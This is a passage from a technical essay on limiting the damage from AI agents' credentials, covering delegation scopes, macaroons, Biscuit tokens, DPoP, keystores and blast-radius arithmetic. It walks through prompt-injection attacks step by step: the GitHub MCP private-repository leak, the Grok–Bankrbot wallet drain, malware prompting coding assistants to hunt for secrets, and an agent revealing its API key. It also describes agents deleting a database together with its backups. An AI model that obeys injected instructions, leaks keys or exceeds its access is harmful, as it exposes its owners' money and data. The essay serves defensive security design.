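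Verifiers also have to count signatures correctly. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-23992* describes a flaw in which go-tuf, a version of TUF in the Go programming language, accepted a threshold of zero and so effectively stopped checking signatures. Ecosyste.ms' *Go-tuf Improperly handles multiple key IDs for the same public keys* describes an older flaw that let one key count twice toward a threshold if it appeared under two identifiers. An attacker needed some control over the trusted list to exploit either flaw, but a threshold is supposed to help in that situation.

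Organizations don't always use thresholds for their top keys. A Thomson Reuters (2026) status page for one of its TUF repositories shows that root and targets each required only one signature in June, and the same person was the only signer for both. The expiry dates did follow the recommended pattern, with about a year for root and targets and about a week for timestamp and snapshot.

### Narrowing authority with each delegation

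Lower in the hierarchy, agents pass authority to sub-agents without a director's involvement. A safe delegation can only narrow that authority, so the sub-agent's scope has to fall within the parent agent's, its expiry can't be later, and its budget can't exceed what the parent has left.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns this into a calculation. A scope has four parts: the resources *R* that an agent may reach, the actions *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the pairs of actions *X* it may not combine. When a parent with scope 1 delegates to a child whose role has scope 2, the child gets

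(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The symbol ∩ means whatever is in both scopes, and ∪ means whatever is in either. A sub-agent therefore can't gain permissions that the agent above it lacks, or drop prohibitions that agent is under. If the purchasing agent may read prices and bank details, and it delegates to a price-comparison agent whose role covers prices and delivery dates, the sub-agent may read only prices.

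The prohibited pairs matter because two permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential files and send email to outsiders can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga tested the system by inserting an attacker's action into the agent's work, as if a prompt injection had already succeeded. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. The share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points depending on the setting. The system blocks only the combinations that someone has listed.

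Muruaga also proves that the blast radius can't grow from parent to child, but the proof requires the child to inherit both the parent's spending limit and the amount already spent. Suppose the purchasing agent has spent $3,000 of its $5,000 for the day. If its sub-agent starts with a new $5,000 budget, the pair can spend $10,000 that day, even though the child's limit is no higher than the parent's.

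If the purchasing agent has $2,000 left and gives two sub-agents a limit of $2,000 each, together they could spend $4,000. Checking each sub-agent's limit against the purchasing agent's doesn't prevent this, because each limit is acceptable on its own. Either the payment service has to deduct every payment from one shared total, or the purchasing agent has to divide the $2,000 between the sub-agents.

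### Tokens that a holder can narrow

An agent can't narrow the scope of an ordinary signed token on its own, because any change invalidates the issuer's signature, so it has to ask the issuer for a narrower token. OAuth can record the chain of agents in the new token, as Muruaga notes, but it doesn't itself compute a smaller scope at each step, which is the gap South described.

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It relies on a keyed one-way function *H*, which combines a secret and a text into a number that nobody can work backward from.

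1. The supplier database has a secret *k*. It creates a token with the identifier "purchasing agent" and computes *s*₀ = *H*(*k*, "purchasing agent"). The agent receives the identifier and *s*₀.
2. To start a sub-agent, the agent adds the restriction "prices only" and computes *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "prices only"). It passes on the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The sub-agent can add "until 15:00" in the same way for an agent of its own.
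4. The database starts from *k*, repeats the calculation with every restriction in order, and compares the result with the number it received. It then checks that the request satisfies all the restrictions.

The sub-agent can't remove "prices only", because it would need *s*₀, which it can't compute from *s*₁. Adding "until 18:00" after "until 15:00" doesn't give it more time, since both restrictions apply.

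The weakness is that every service that verifies a macaroon needs the secret *k* and could therefore forge one, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*. This doesn't matter much if the supplier database is the only verifier. But if the mailbox and the payment service share *k* with it, an intruder at any of the three can create tokens for all of them.

Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, so a verifier needs only the issuer's public key, and an intruder who breaks into the verifier can't use that key to forge tokens. The issuer signs the first block of permissions, and each holder can append a block with further restrictions. Each block contains a new public key. A holder passes on the token with only the private key that matches its last block, which lets the recipient add another block but not remove earlier ones.

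Prakash builds an agent protocol on Biscuit in which the first block also contains a budget, an expiry date and the maximum number of delegations. Each delegation adds 340–380 bytes, so five add less than two kilobytes, and checking a chain of that length takes under a millisecond. Speed and size are therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. The system rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, but an attacker with different ideas would test its security better than its designer.

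A verifier can enforce a scope using the token alone. For example, it can reject a request for bank details if the token allows "prices only". But to enforce a budget written into the token, it also needs a record of how much the agent has already spent, so somebody has to keep a running total.

Smart accounts combine the two. A smart account is a blockchain account in which a program, rather than a single key, decides which payments are valid. The owner registers a session key, a temporary key for the agent, along with an expiry date, a list of permitted recipients and a spending limit. The program checks each payment against those limits and records the total spent. A thief with the purchasing agent's session key could spend only what remained of that day's $5,000, and only with the permitted recipients. The program must also prevent the session key from changing the account's settings,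 or the thief could raise the limit first. Under the rule for ranking keys, a session key that could register other session keys would be as powerful as the owner's.

None of these methods helps if the sub-agent can read the purchasing agent's wider credential from the same machine. Tokens narrowed offline are also harder to track, because the issuer may not know which sub-agents exist when it has to revoke their tokens.

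### Human approval and approval fatigue

For some actions, even a narrow standing permission gives the agent too much authority, and the company may want a person to approve each one. Approval works like a threshold across roles, with the payment service requiring one signature from the agent's key and another from a person's. Neither a thief with the payment key nor a hijacked agent can then pay alone.

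Like the payment limits, this check has to happen outside the model. Muruaga stresses that an instruction to "always ask before deleting" isn't equivalent to a gateway that blocks deletions without approval. In Ganesan's design, the program that holds the keys sends a summary of the action to the person's device. The person's passkey then signs a fingerprint of that exact action, so nobody can reuse the approval for another payment.

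Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains reviewers to approve by reflex. Ganesan acknowledges the same danger, limits approvals to actions that the mandate lists, and says user studies are needed to learn whether people read the requests carefully. Neither provides measurements, so a company shouldn't assume that a second signature means someone considered the request.

Which actions need approval probably matters more than how many do. For the purchasing agent, requiring approval when a supplier's bank account changes is better than requiring it for every invoice or only for large payments. Such changes might happen a few times a year, and the reviewer can check each one by phoning the supplier on a known number. If the agent pays ten invoices a day, reviewing every invoice would mean about 2,500 decisions a year, nearly all of them routine. Reviewing only large payments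 would miss the $480 invoice with the attacker's bank details.

Jarmak recommends grouping low-level steps into one meaningful decision. For example, a manager could approve a batch of payments to known accounts instead of approving each step of sending it. Deletions, credential changes and policy changes should remain separate decisions, because an approval for routine work could otherwise cover an increase in the agent's own authority.

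### Why revoking should be easier than granting

Wrongly revoking the purchasing agent's payment credential delays payments to suppliers by a few hours, while wrongly granting one can let an attacker take up to $5,000 a day. The company should require less evidence and fewer people to revoke a credential than to grant one, because a mistaken revocation is cheaper and easier to undo.

In Ganesan's design, a credential works only after a person has signed a mandate, but an administrator can revoke it alone. So can an automatic check, for example when the device fails a new inspection or the activity log has a gap.

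TUF is a poor model for revoking agents' keys. A role revokes a delegation by signing a new list that omits it, so revoking takes the same keys as granting. To revoke a stolen targets key, enough holders of the root keys have to get out their offline devices. TUF compensates with expiry dates. The Update Framework's *Security* says trust should end if nobody renews it. These delays may be acceptable for software updates, where a thief usually needs the keys for several roles to do serious harm, but they are too long for an agent that can send money every few minutes.

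The company's hierarchy therefore has separate revocation keys. One person on the security team can use the ordinary key to stop an agent. The emergency key can revoke the issuing key, which stops every agent at once, so the company might reasonably require two people to use it.

Making revocation easier also makes sabotage easier. A thief with the ordinary revocation key could stop the agent that watches for intrusions just before an attack. They could also shut down many agents at once, hoping that hurried staff will approve new credentials without checking who asked for them. Where revocation is automatic, an attacker may be able to trigger it without the key by corrupting the activity log.

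The company can limit the damage by giving each group of agents its own revocation key. A revocation key should never be able to restore a credential, because restoring access is a grant and should take the slower route. In TUF, a computer rejects a new snapshot that drops any targets list named in the previous one. Verifiers could likewise reject a revocation list that drops an unexpired credential, which would stop a thief from quietly making a stolen key valid again.

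### When one credential also opens the backups

A company can rank its keys carefully and still accidentally let one key work at two levels. Jarmak recounts a case from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company couldn't restore the backups because the database credential also worked on the backup store. The account comes from the person involved and nobody has verified it independently, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the flaw is easy to understand and look for.

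The architecture diagram presumably showed the database and its backups as separate, but one credential could delete both. The backups were meant to survive a failure of the database, but an agent that deleted the database by mistake could make the same mistake with the backups.

Jarmak recommends that the agent have no access to any credential that can delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten how long the company keeps it. The agent should also be unable to obtain such a credential by asking for more access. If the agent needs to know when the last backup succeeded, it can check a read-only status page.

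The same applies to the purchasing company's other means of recovery. If the agent's identity key gave access to the revocation key, a thief with the identity key could prevent the security team from stopping the agent. If the issuer's administrator could open the directors' devices, an intruder who took over the issuer could replace the root keys as well.

Jarmak thinks an agent's ordinary access should be read-only, with a separate short-lived permission for each change. Read access can be fairly broad, because another company reported that agents with too little visibility made decisions from incomplete information. It shouldn't be unlimited, since an agent can leak anything it can read.

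Jarmak recommends testing these boundaries in both directions. For the purchasing agent, the test on a copy of the system could have four parts:

1. With its ordinary credential, the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, and the database refuses.
2. With a temporary credential for that one change, the agent succeeds.
3. With the same temporary credential, it tries to delete the supplier, and the database refuses.
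4. With each credential in turn, it tries to delete a backup, and the backup store refuses every time.

The company should repeat the test whenever someone changes a role, a scope or a tool, because any of these changes can open a new route between levels.

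## Where keys are kept and what a hijacked agent can still do

The purchasing agent's separate keys may all be stored in one environment file, a text file of settings that a program loads when it starts. A thief who reads that file gets all the keys, so separating them achieves very little.

### The Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool that developers download millions of times a week. On each computer where one was installed, malware searched common file locations and environment variables (settings a program holds while it runs) and posted any credentials it found to a public GitHub repository.

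GitGuardian (2025) recovered 2,349 distinct secrets from these repositories, most often credentials for GitHub, npm (the public library of JavaScript packages), Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. GitGuardian attributes them to 1,079 machines in its summary, although that figure is strictly the number of repositories with at least one secret. About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. The day after the first leak, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

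The malware also prompted AI coding tools on the infected machines to search for secrets. It tried this on 366 machines, and on 95 of them the tool wrote the requested file. GitGuardian found that many of the tools refused, some of them explicitly. The refusals didn't protect the keys, because the malware could also read the files itself.

Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared a month later. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, it collected tokens from configuration files and environment variables, then logged in to npm as the developer whose token it had stolen. The worm published infected versions of every package the token gave it access to, and used each new victim's tokens to spread further. Wiz, a cloud security company, believes the first infections came from tokens stolen in the Nx attack.

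The worm returned in November 2025. GitGuardian analyzed 20,649 repositories of stolen data from that wave and found a dump of the victim's environment variables in every one. The repositories contained 33,185 distinct secrets, of which 3,760 were still valid when GitGuardian checked. About a fifth of the infected machines were GitHub runners, which build and test software automatically.

A third campaign began in August 2026. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) traces it to a popular package's maintainer's stolen credentials, which gave the worm access to packages with more than 1.3 billion combined monthly downloads.

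In each case the malware took whatever it could find, so it would have taken ten separate keys as easily as one. Separate keys limit a theft only if the thief has to break into more than one place to collect them.

### Four places to keep a key

An owner can leave a key in the agent's environment, have a secrets manager give it to the agent when needed, have a broker outside the agent attach it to requests, or keep it in hardware that signs on request.

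| Arrangement | What the model can see | What malware on the agent's machine can take | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's environment | The key, if the agent can read files or run commands | Every key in the environment | Use or reveal every key |
| Secrets manager | The key, if it reaches a file, variable or output that the agent can read | Keys in memory, and any others that the agent's login can fetch | Use any key it can fetch, and perhaps reveal it |
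| Broker | Requests and replies | No keys, if the broker runs elsewhere, but it may be able to send requests through the broker | Make any request that the broker accepts |
| Hardware keystore | Signatures | Signatures while it can reach the keystore | Get anything signed that the keystore accepts |

A secrets manager stores keys in encrypted form and gives them to authorized programs. The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* recommends keeping agents' keys in a secrets manager, replacing them automatically and preventing each agent from fetching another's tokens. Storing keys this way removes the file that the Nx malware looked for. But the program that requests a key still receives it in usable form and holds it in memory. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* points out that a copy of that memory contains the key,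 even if the program never writes it to disk.

The agent also needs a credential to log in to the secrets manager, and malware can steal that instead. Microsoft found that the August 2026 worm could use the credentials it had collected to log in to two such stores, HashiCorp Vault and Amazon's, and request more secrets, but did not measure how often this succeeded. GitGuardian observed that the worm's file for cloud secrets had almost always been empty in the November wave, so this technique may be fairly new. An agent's login to the manager should open only the keys that agent needs, because anyone who steals a login that opens all the company's keys can use all of them.

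A broker is a separate program that holds the credentials. The agent sends a request without a key, and the broker adds the right one and forwards it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that credentials that never enter the agent's sandbox (the closed environment where it runs) can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service built this way, in which the program that calls the model runs separately from the sandbox where the agent's code runs.

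The broker still sends an ordinary bearer token or API key to the service, so anyone who breaks into the service or the broker can copy it. Ganesan raises this objection and adds that no standard exists for such brokers. A broker that runs on the agent's machine under the same user account gives little protection, because malware with that account's rights may be able to read the broker's memory. The broker must also control which credential goes to which address. If the agent could ask it to send the database key to any website, a hijacked agent would have the key sent to the attacker's site.

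A hardware keystore is a device that creates a private key internally and never releases it. It may be a smart card, a chip on the computer's main board called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), or a larger unit shared by many machines called a hardware security module (HSM). A program sends the keystore a message and gets back a signature. Malware can't copy the key, but it can request signatures for as long as it can reach the keystore.

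The purchasing company would need a mix of these. Its identity, payment and log keys are private keys used only for signing, so they can go in hardware. The database and the model provider require a secret string, and a chip can't substitute a signature for it, so those API keys belong with a broker on another machine. The mailbox token belongs there too, unless the mail service accepts key-bound tokens.

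### The limits of DPoP

*RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines DPoP, in which the agent signs a short note, called a proof, each time it uses a key-bound token to make a request. The proof includes the request's type and address, and a fingerprint of the token, so it works only with that token. The verifier refuses a proof that isn't recent.

Suppose the supplier database accepts such tokens in place of its API key. A dishonest service that receives the agent's token can't use it there, because it can't sign a proof for the database's address. Someone who captures both the token and its proof could resend them to the same address until the proof expires. The database can prevent this by storing each proof's serial number, but Fett and colleagues concede that this isn't always feasible when several servers handle requests to one address without sharing their records.

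DPoP doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the agent's software. If the private key is in hardware, the attacker can't copy it but can use it to sign new proofs for as long as the agent is online. The attacker can also sign proofs in advance, to use after the agent is disconnected. Suppose the agent's token is valid until 18:00. At 9:00, malware on the agent's machine uses the key to sign hundreds of proofs dated throughout the day, then copies them and the token off the machine. The company disconnects the agent at 10:00, but the attacker can keep reading supplier records until 18:00.

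To prevent this, the database can require every proof to contain a nonce, an unpredictable value that the database issues and changes regularly. The attacker can't sign a proof in the morning for use in the afternoon, because the afternoon's nonce hasn't been issued yet. Fett and colleagues make nonces optional, but advise against long-lived tokens for services that don't use nonces.

An attacker may also obtain a token bound to their own key. If a hijacked agent can choose the public key in a token request, the attacker can supply theirs and use the token from another machine. The software that requests tokens from the issuer should therefore use only the key in the agent's keystore and ignore any other key the model supplies.

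A DPoP proof covers the type and address of a request but not its contents, nor the part of the address after the question mark, where many services expect the search terms. The encrypted connection protects the contents in transit, but a compromised program at either end could replace "pay $480 to supplier A" with "pay $480 to supplier B", and the proof would still be valid. The purchasing agent's payment key avoids this weakness because its signature covers the payment order.

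### Why the model should not name the destination

The signature in a DPoP proof is only as reliable as the address in it. Suppose a supplier's email claims that the payment service has moved to a new website, which actually belongs to an attacker. The agent tries to log in there:

1. The attacker's site contacts the real payment service, which sends it a login challenge.
2. The site passes the challenge to the agent.
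3. The model, which believes it is talking to the payment service, asks the keystore to sign the challenge for the payment service.
4. The attacker forwards the signature and is logged in as the agent.

In Ganesan's design, step 3 fails because the address is supplied by the runtime, the program that launches the agent and controls its network connections. The runtime reports the attacker's address, and the authenticator signs nothing because it has no key for that address. Passkeys protect people from fake websites in the same way, because the browser supplies the address and the person doesn't have to notice a misspelling. An email can mislead the model about which site it is connected to, but it doesn't change the address of the connection.

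This protection restricts which service receives a request, but not which account receives the money, so it would allow an order to send $480 to the attacker's bank account through the genuine payment service. Restricting destinations doesn't stop every leak either. Ganesan describes a 2026 incident in which a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which then leaked their secrets through the code-hosting site they were working on. A list of permitted destinations would have included that site because the agents needed it.

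### Assurance levels

The payment service can't tell from a signature whether an agent keeps its key in a chip or in a text file. Many chips can provide attestation, a signed statement about where a key is and how the device protects it, but each manufacturer uses its own format. Ganesan's authenticator translates these statements into four assurance levels, so a service can require, for example, at least AL2 for payments without knowing every kind of chip.

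| Level | Where the key is | What malware on the same machine might do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | Copy the key |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without separate hardware, or only a cloud provider's confirmation of which program is running | Possibly copy the key or its tokens |
| AL2 | Secure hardware, on a machine that doesn't isolate the agent's software | Request signatures |
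| AL3 | A protected environment that also isolates the agent's code and checks which software is running | Neither, unless it gets inside |

AL2 and AL3 differ in how well they protect keys from misuse. At AL2, on an ordinary laptop with a TPM, the authenticator is meant to sign only for programs it launched. This check runs in software, and Ganesan admits that someone with administrator rights can defeat it. At AL3, the hardware separates the agent from other programs on the machine and withholds the keys if someone has altered the software.

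Even AL3 doesn't prevent prompt injection. An unaltered agent in a perfectly isolated environment can still read an email containing an attacker's instructions and follow them, and its attestation will remain correct. The payment service can therefore infer from a high level that nobody has copied the key, but it learns little about whether the company wanted the payment.

### A test of hardware keys for agents

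*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, published in August 2026, examines this remaining problem. It calls an agent with access to a keystore a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks. The proposed system puts four layers of checks in front of the hardware:

1. A registry lists the agents that may use the keystore and the tools each may call.
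2. Each agent gets a short session with a maximum number of signatures. The session records the user's original request word for word, before the agent reads anything else, so that later text can't change it.
3. Fixed rules check every request. The operator can record a fingerprint of the exact document in advance, and the system then refuses to sign any other. It also marks a session in which the agent has fetched a web page.
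4. A second language model judges whether the signature fits the original request. If it is unsure, if the session is marked, or if the operator recorded no fingerprint, a person has to approve.
5. The keystore signs.

The researchers built this as an MCP server. They ran the attack tests on SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore, and separately confirmed that the server worked with a real TPM. They used injections from AgentDojo that told the agent to sign the wrong document or reveal a private key. Across three models, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 runs (18.1%) without the protections and in none of 144 with them. The models attempted ten legitimate tasks with the protections on, and the system blocked none of them. A fourth model followed only one injection in 48 without protection, so the researchers left it out of the main result.

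The most informative attacks in this test tried to make the agent sign a wrong document. In those runs, the unprotected agent used the keystore but none of the other layers, and 18 of 108 attacks succeeded. Moving the key into a keystore therefore doesn't stop an attacker from getting things signed. The attacks that tried to reveal a key are less informative, because the protected system had no key file to find, so they could only fail against it.

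The zero also depends on the operator recording the right fingerprint before each run. Any other document then fails a simple comparison, however convincing the injection was. A company can do this for a contract it has already approved, but what the purchasing agent will pay depends on an invoice it hasn't opened yet. The paper suggests recording the recipient and amount of a payment in advance. The company could at least record each supplier's bank account, which would stop the $480 payment to the attacker.

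Without a fingerprint, the system asks a person every time. In one set of these tests, attacks on two models succeeded in 87% and 100% of runs without protection and in none with it. But nobody reviewed the requests, so they expired and the system treated them as refused. The tests show that the system waits for a person, but they don't show whether a tired manager would make the right decision.

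The second language model can easily be bypassed because it is given a file's name and size but not its contents. When the user had asked for "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", the model blocked every attempt. When the attacker used "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", it blocked none in 60 runs. An attacker who sends a false invoice would naturally give it a plausible name. The paper therefore uses the model to spare people from handling some obvious cases, and doesn't rely on it for security.

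The real TPM was also slow, taking about a third of a second per signature, compared with a thousandth of a second for the imitation. With 20 agents sharing the chip, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because their five-minute sessions ran out while they waited. The delay would hardly matter for a purchasing agent that pays ten invoices a day, but a company with many agents would need faster hardware or several chips.

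The paper also warns that an agent can sometimes bypass all the checks. Developers often use the same kind of keystore to sign their own code, through ordinary tools that contact it directly. If an agent can run commands on a developer's computer and shares the developer's key, it can use those tools to get a signature without passing through any of the layers. People and agents therefore need separate keys, even within a single device.

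### How theft and misuse end

When the payment key is in a keystore, an attacker can sign new payments only while controlling the agent or its machine. If the company notices the hijack and disconnects the keystore, the attacker can't sign anything after that. But if the attacker has copied the key, disconnecting the agent doesn't help, because the copy works from any computer until every verifier rejects it.

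Stolen credentials can keep working for days after the theft becomes public. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech*, an analysis by a company that sells credential security, found that some cloud and build-system credentials from the November 2025 worm still worked more than 72 hours after the theft became public. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* cites a count by Wiz that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid on December 1, a week after the attack. The owners of these credentials had to learn of the theft, find the key and revoke it. The owner of a hijacked agent also has to notice the problem, but if someone outside the agent controls its connection to the keystore, cutting that connection stops new signatures in one step.

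Cutting off the agent doesn't undo what it has already signed. Payment orders may be waiting at the bank, and proofs signed in advance may work until a token expires. The August 2026 worm published infected packages that could also outlast its access. Microsoft found that the worm could publish them without stealing an npm token, by using the identity that GitHub issues to an automated build job. npm accepts that identity in place of a stored token if the package's owner has registered the job as a trusted publisher. The packages carried valid evidence of their origin because they did come from that job. Stopping the job prevents further releases, but people can still install the infected packages until someone removes them.

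The same worm was also designed to discourage owners from revoking a stolen key. In some cases, according to Microsoft, it installed a program that monitored a stolen GitHub token and contained destructive code that would run if the owner revoked the token. Microsoft advises owners to revoke and replace exposed credentials from a computer they know is clean.

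## How much damage separation prevents

Jarmak defines the blast radius of a key or an agent as everything an attacker can reach with it before someone has to give a new authorization. For the purchasing agent's payment key, the blast radius is mostly money, so the company can calculate it. The purchasing company's figures below are invented.

### A limit on the loss from one key

The loss from a compromised payment key can't exceed the smaller of two amounts:

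loss ≤ min(cap, rate of loss × exposure time)

The cap is the most the payment service will let the key spend in total. The rate of loss is how fast an attacker can take money, and the exposure time is the time from the compromise until every verifier refuses the key.

Suppose the payment service checks the $500 ceiling on each payment but not the daily total, and accepts one payment a second. A thief can then empty the $200,000 account in 400 seconds. If the service also enforces the $5,000 daily total, the thief can take $5,000 for each full or partial calendar day of exposure.

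| Exposure | Loss without a daily total | Loss with a $5,000 daily total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 1 minute | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 400 seconds | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 minutes, across midnight | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Three weeks, from noon to noon | $200,000 | $110,000 |

With the daily total, the thief reaches the limit in ten seconds. No security team can notice a theft and revoke a key that quickly, so revoking it only protects the money for the following days. The company should therefore set the daily total at an amount it can afford to lose.

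Three weeks of exposure costs so much because the allowance resets every midnight. A limit on the total a credential can spend over its lifetime caps the loss, even if the company never notices the theft. If the issuer gives the agent a task credential for one batch of invoices worth $3,000, a thief who copies it can take at most $3,000.

These caps, like the $500 ceiling, work only if they are outside the agent's control. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on blockchain payments by agents, recommends enforcing spending caps and lists of approved recipients as close as possible to the wallet, the software that controls the money. It leaves rules that need judgment, such as whether a recipient is appropriate, to systems further from the wallet.

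### What separate keys change on average

The company can also estimate its expected yearly loss by multiplying each key's chance of being compromised that year by the amount a thief would take, then adding up the results. Suppose one key controls the whole $200,000 and has a 5% chance of being compromised each year. If a thief would take everything, the expected loss is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000.

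The company now divides the money among three accounts with separate keys. The first holds $5,000 for the agent's payments, the second holds $15,000 for topping up the first, and the third holds the remaining $180,000. If each key still has a 5% chance of compromise, the expected loss is $250 + $750 + $9,000, which is again $10,000.

Finally, the company moves the third key to a device that never goes online, which reduces the key's yearly chance of compromise to 0.1%. The expected loss from that key falls from $9,000 to $180, and the total falls to $1,180.

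| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Largest loss from one key | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | $10,000 | $200,000 | 5% |
| Three keys, all online | $10,000 | $180,000 | 14.3% |
| Three keys, the largest offline | $1,180 | $180,000 | 9.8% |

The last column assumes that thieves compromise each key independently. The expected loss doesn't depend on that assumption.

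Splitting a key lowers the expected loss only if it puts most of the authority where an attacker is unlikely to reach it. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) derives the same result for issuers that each control a group of credentials. If every issuer is equally likely to be compromised, the expected loss is the same however the owner divides the credentials among them. Dividing them helps only when the risks differ or when the owner cares about the worst case.

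Limiting the worst case can be a good enough reason to split a key. With three equal accounts of about $66,700, the expected loss would still be $10,000, but a single theft couldn't take more than a third of the money. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $200,000 might accept a higher chance of losing $66,700.

The 0.1% is a guess, but even at 1% the total would be $2,800, still far below $10,000. The two online accounts hold only $20,000, so if the agent spends its full allowance, someone has to fetch the offline key's device every four days. Each use also exposes the key a little.

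The company could instead keep one key and rely on the daily total. If it always revokes a stolen key within two calendar days, the expected loss is 5% of $10,000, or $500, which is less than under the offline arrangement. If a theft goes unnoticed for three weeks, the expected loss is $5,500. A daily total therefore works well only if the company notices thefts quickly, whereas an offline key protects the reserve even if it doesn't.

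### Two stolen model keys

The purchasing agent's model key can't move money the way its payment key can, but it can still lead to large expenses, as an incident at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, shows.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the server, asked an agent to reveal its API key, and used the key for about three weeks. The attacker spent about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

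METR had no way to put a spending limit on this kind of key, so the loss depended only on how fast the credits were spent and how long the key was exposed. Spending averaged about $29,000 a day, so revoking the key after two days would have kept the loss to about $57,000. A limit of $5,000 a day would have kept it to about $110,000 even over the full three weeks. METR says the theft didn't stand out because its own evaluations use so many credits and cause so many errors. There was also no bill to alert anyone.

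The attacker had added their own login key to the server, so they could also have taken a replacement API key from it. METR shut down the server and replaced every credential on it.

Separation did limit the damage in another way, because the stolen key gave access only to public models. METR keeps more sensitive credentials, such as those for unreleased models or models without safeguards, behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. METR believes the attacker got nothing beyond the one key, and an outside security firm validated its findings. This is good evidence that separate keys can limit the damage from a theft, though METR can't know what the attacker would have done with broader access.

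Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a small company of three developers in Mexico whose Google key was apparently compromised in February 2026. One of the developers wrote on Reddit that they normally paid about $180 a month and were charged about $82,000 for two days. A hard spending limit of ten times their usual bill would have stopped the loss at about $1,800.

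Thieves have a growing market for this kind of access. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google found the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. The purchasing company should therefore cap its model key as carefully as its payment key. Without a cap, a stolen model key could easily cost the company more than the $110,000 a thief could take with the payment key in three weeks.

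### Data that a thief has already read

The formula works for money because a thief takes a little at a time and the company can stop the rest, but it works less well for data. If the supplier database has 2,000 records and answers 100 requests a second, a thief can copy it in 20 seconds. The company could limit the agent to 50 records a day, which would stretch the theft to 40 days. But the company can't take back a record the thief has read, and the thief may use a supplier's bank details for fraud months after the company revokes the key.

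A demonstration from May 2025 shows how little reading an attacker may need. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers connected an agent to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had a public code repository and several private ones. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker posted an issue (a bug report or comment) in the public repository, with instructions for the agent hidden in it.
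2. The owner asked the agent to look at the open issues there.
3. The agent read the attacker's instructions and fetched information from the private repositories.
4. The agent published that information in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and their salary. By default, the program that ran the agent requires the user to confirm each action, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow actions.

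*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent could read the private repositories because it worked through the user's own account. The attack did not require a bug in the server. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak. The agent would still have followed the attacker's instructions, but it could not have read or published anything private.

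Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also argues that fixed permissions can make an agent less useful, and proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that allows one repository per session. An agent could work on a private repository in the morning and the public one in the afternoon. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such rules, so it stands to gain from this solution, but the rule would have blocked step 3.

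### Keys that a thief takes together

The calculation with three keys assumed that each key had its own chance of compromise. If the company keeps all three in one file, and there is a 5% chance that someone steals the file, the company has a 5% chance of losing the whole $200,000 at once. If someone leaves a backup copy of the offline key in that file, the key's chance of compromise returns to at least 5%, and the expected loss returns to about $10,000.

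Thieves collect keys in bulk, as they did with the worms that searched developers' machines. Google's researchers also found a server that organized and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to Biometric Update. In a separate case, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a group of agents to plan, build and carry out a mass credential theft in less than six hours.

### Permissions that become dangerous together

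The GitHub agent could read private data, take in text from strangers and publish its results. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post with the same title as the original report.

The permissions can also belong to different agents. In May 2026, someone took tokens worth about $155,000–$180,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the AI on the social network X, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X. The attacker apparently sent Grok a message in Morse code containing an instruction to Bankrbot, an automated service for launching crypto tokens. Grok decoded the message and posted the instruction. Bankrbot treated the post as an order and sent the tokens.

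The attack required only that Grok could post text and that Bankrbot worked as designed. The attacker didn't steal a private key. A cap on transfers would have reduced the loss, and a list of approved recipients would probably have prevented it.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for such combinations before deploying the agents. The owner draws a map with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep only the important arrows, the owner calculates how far apart the agents' permissions are:

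distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

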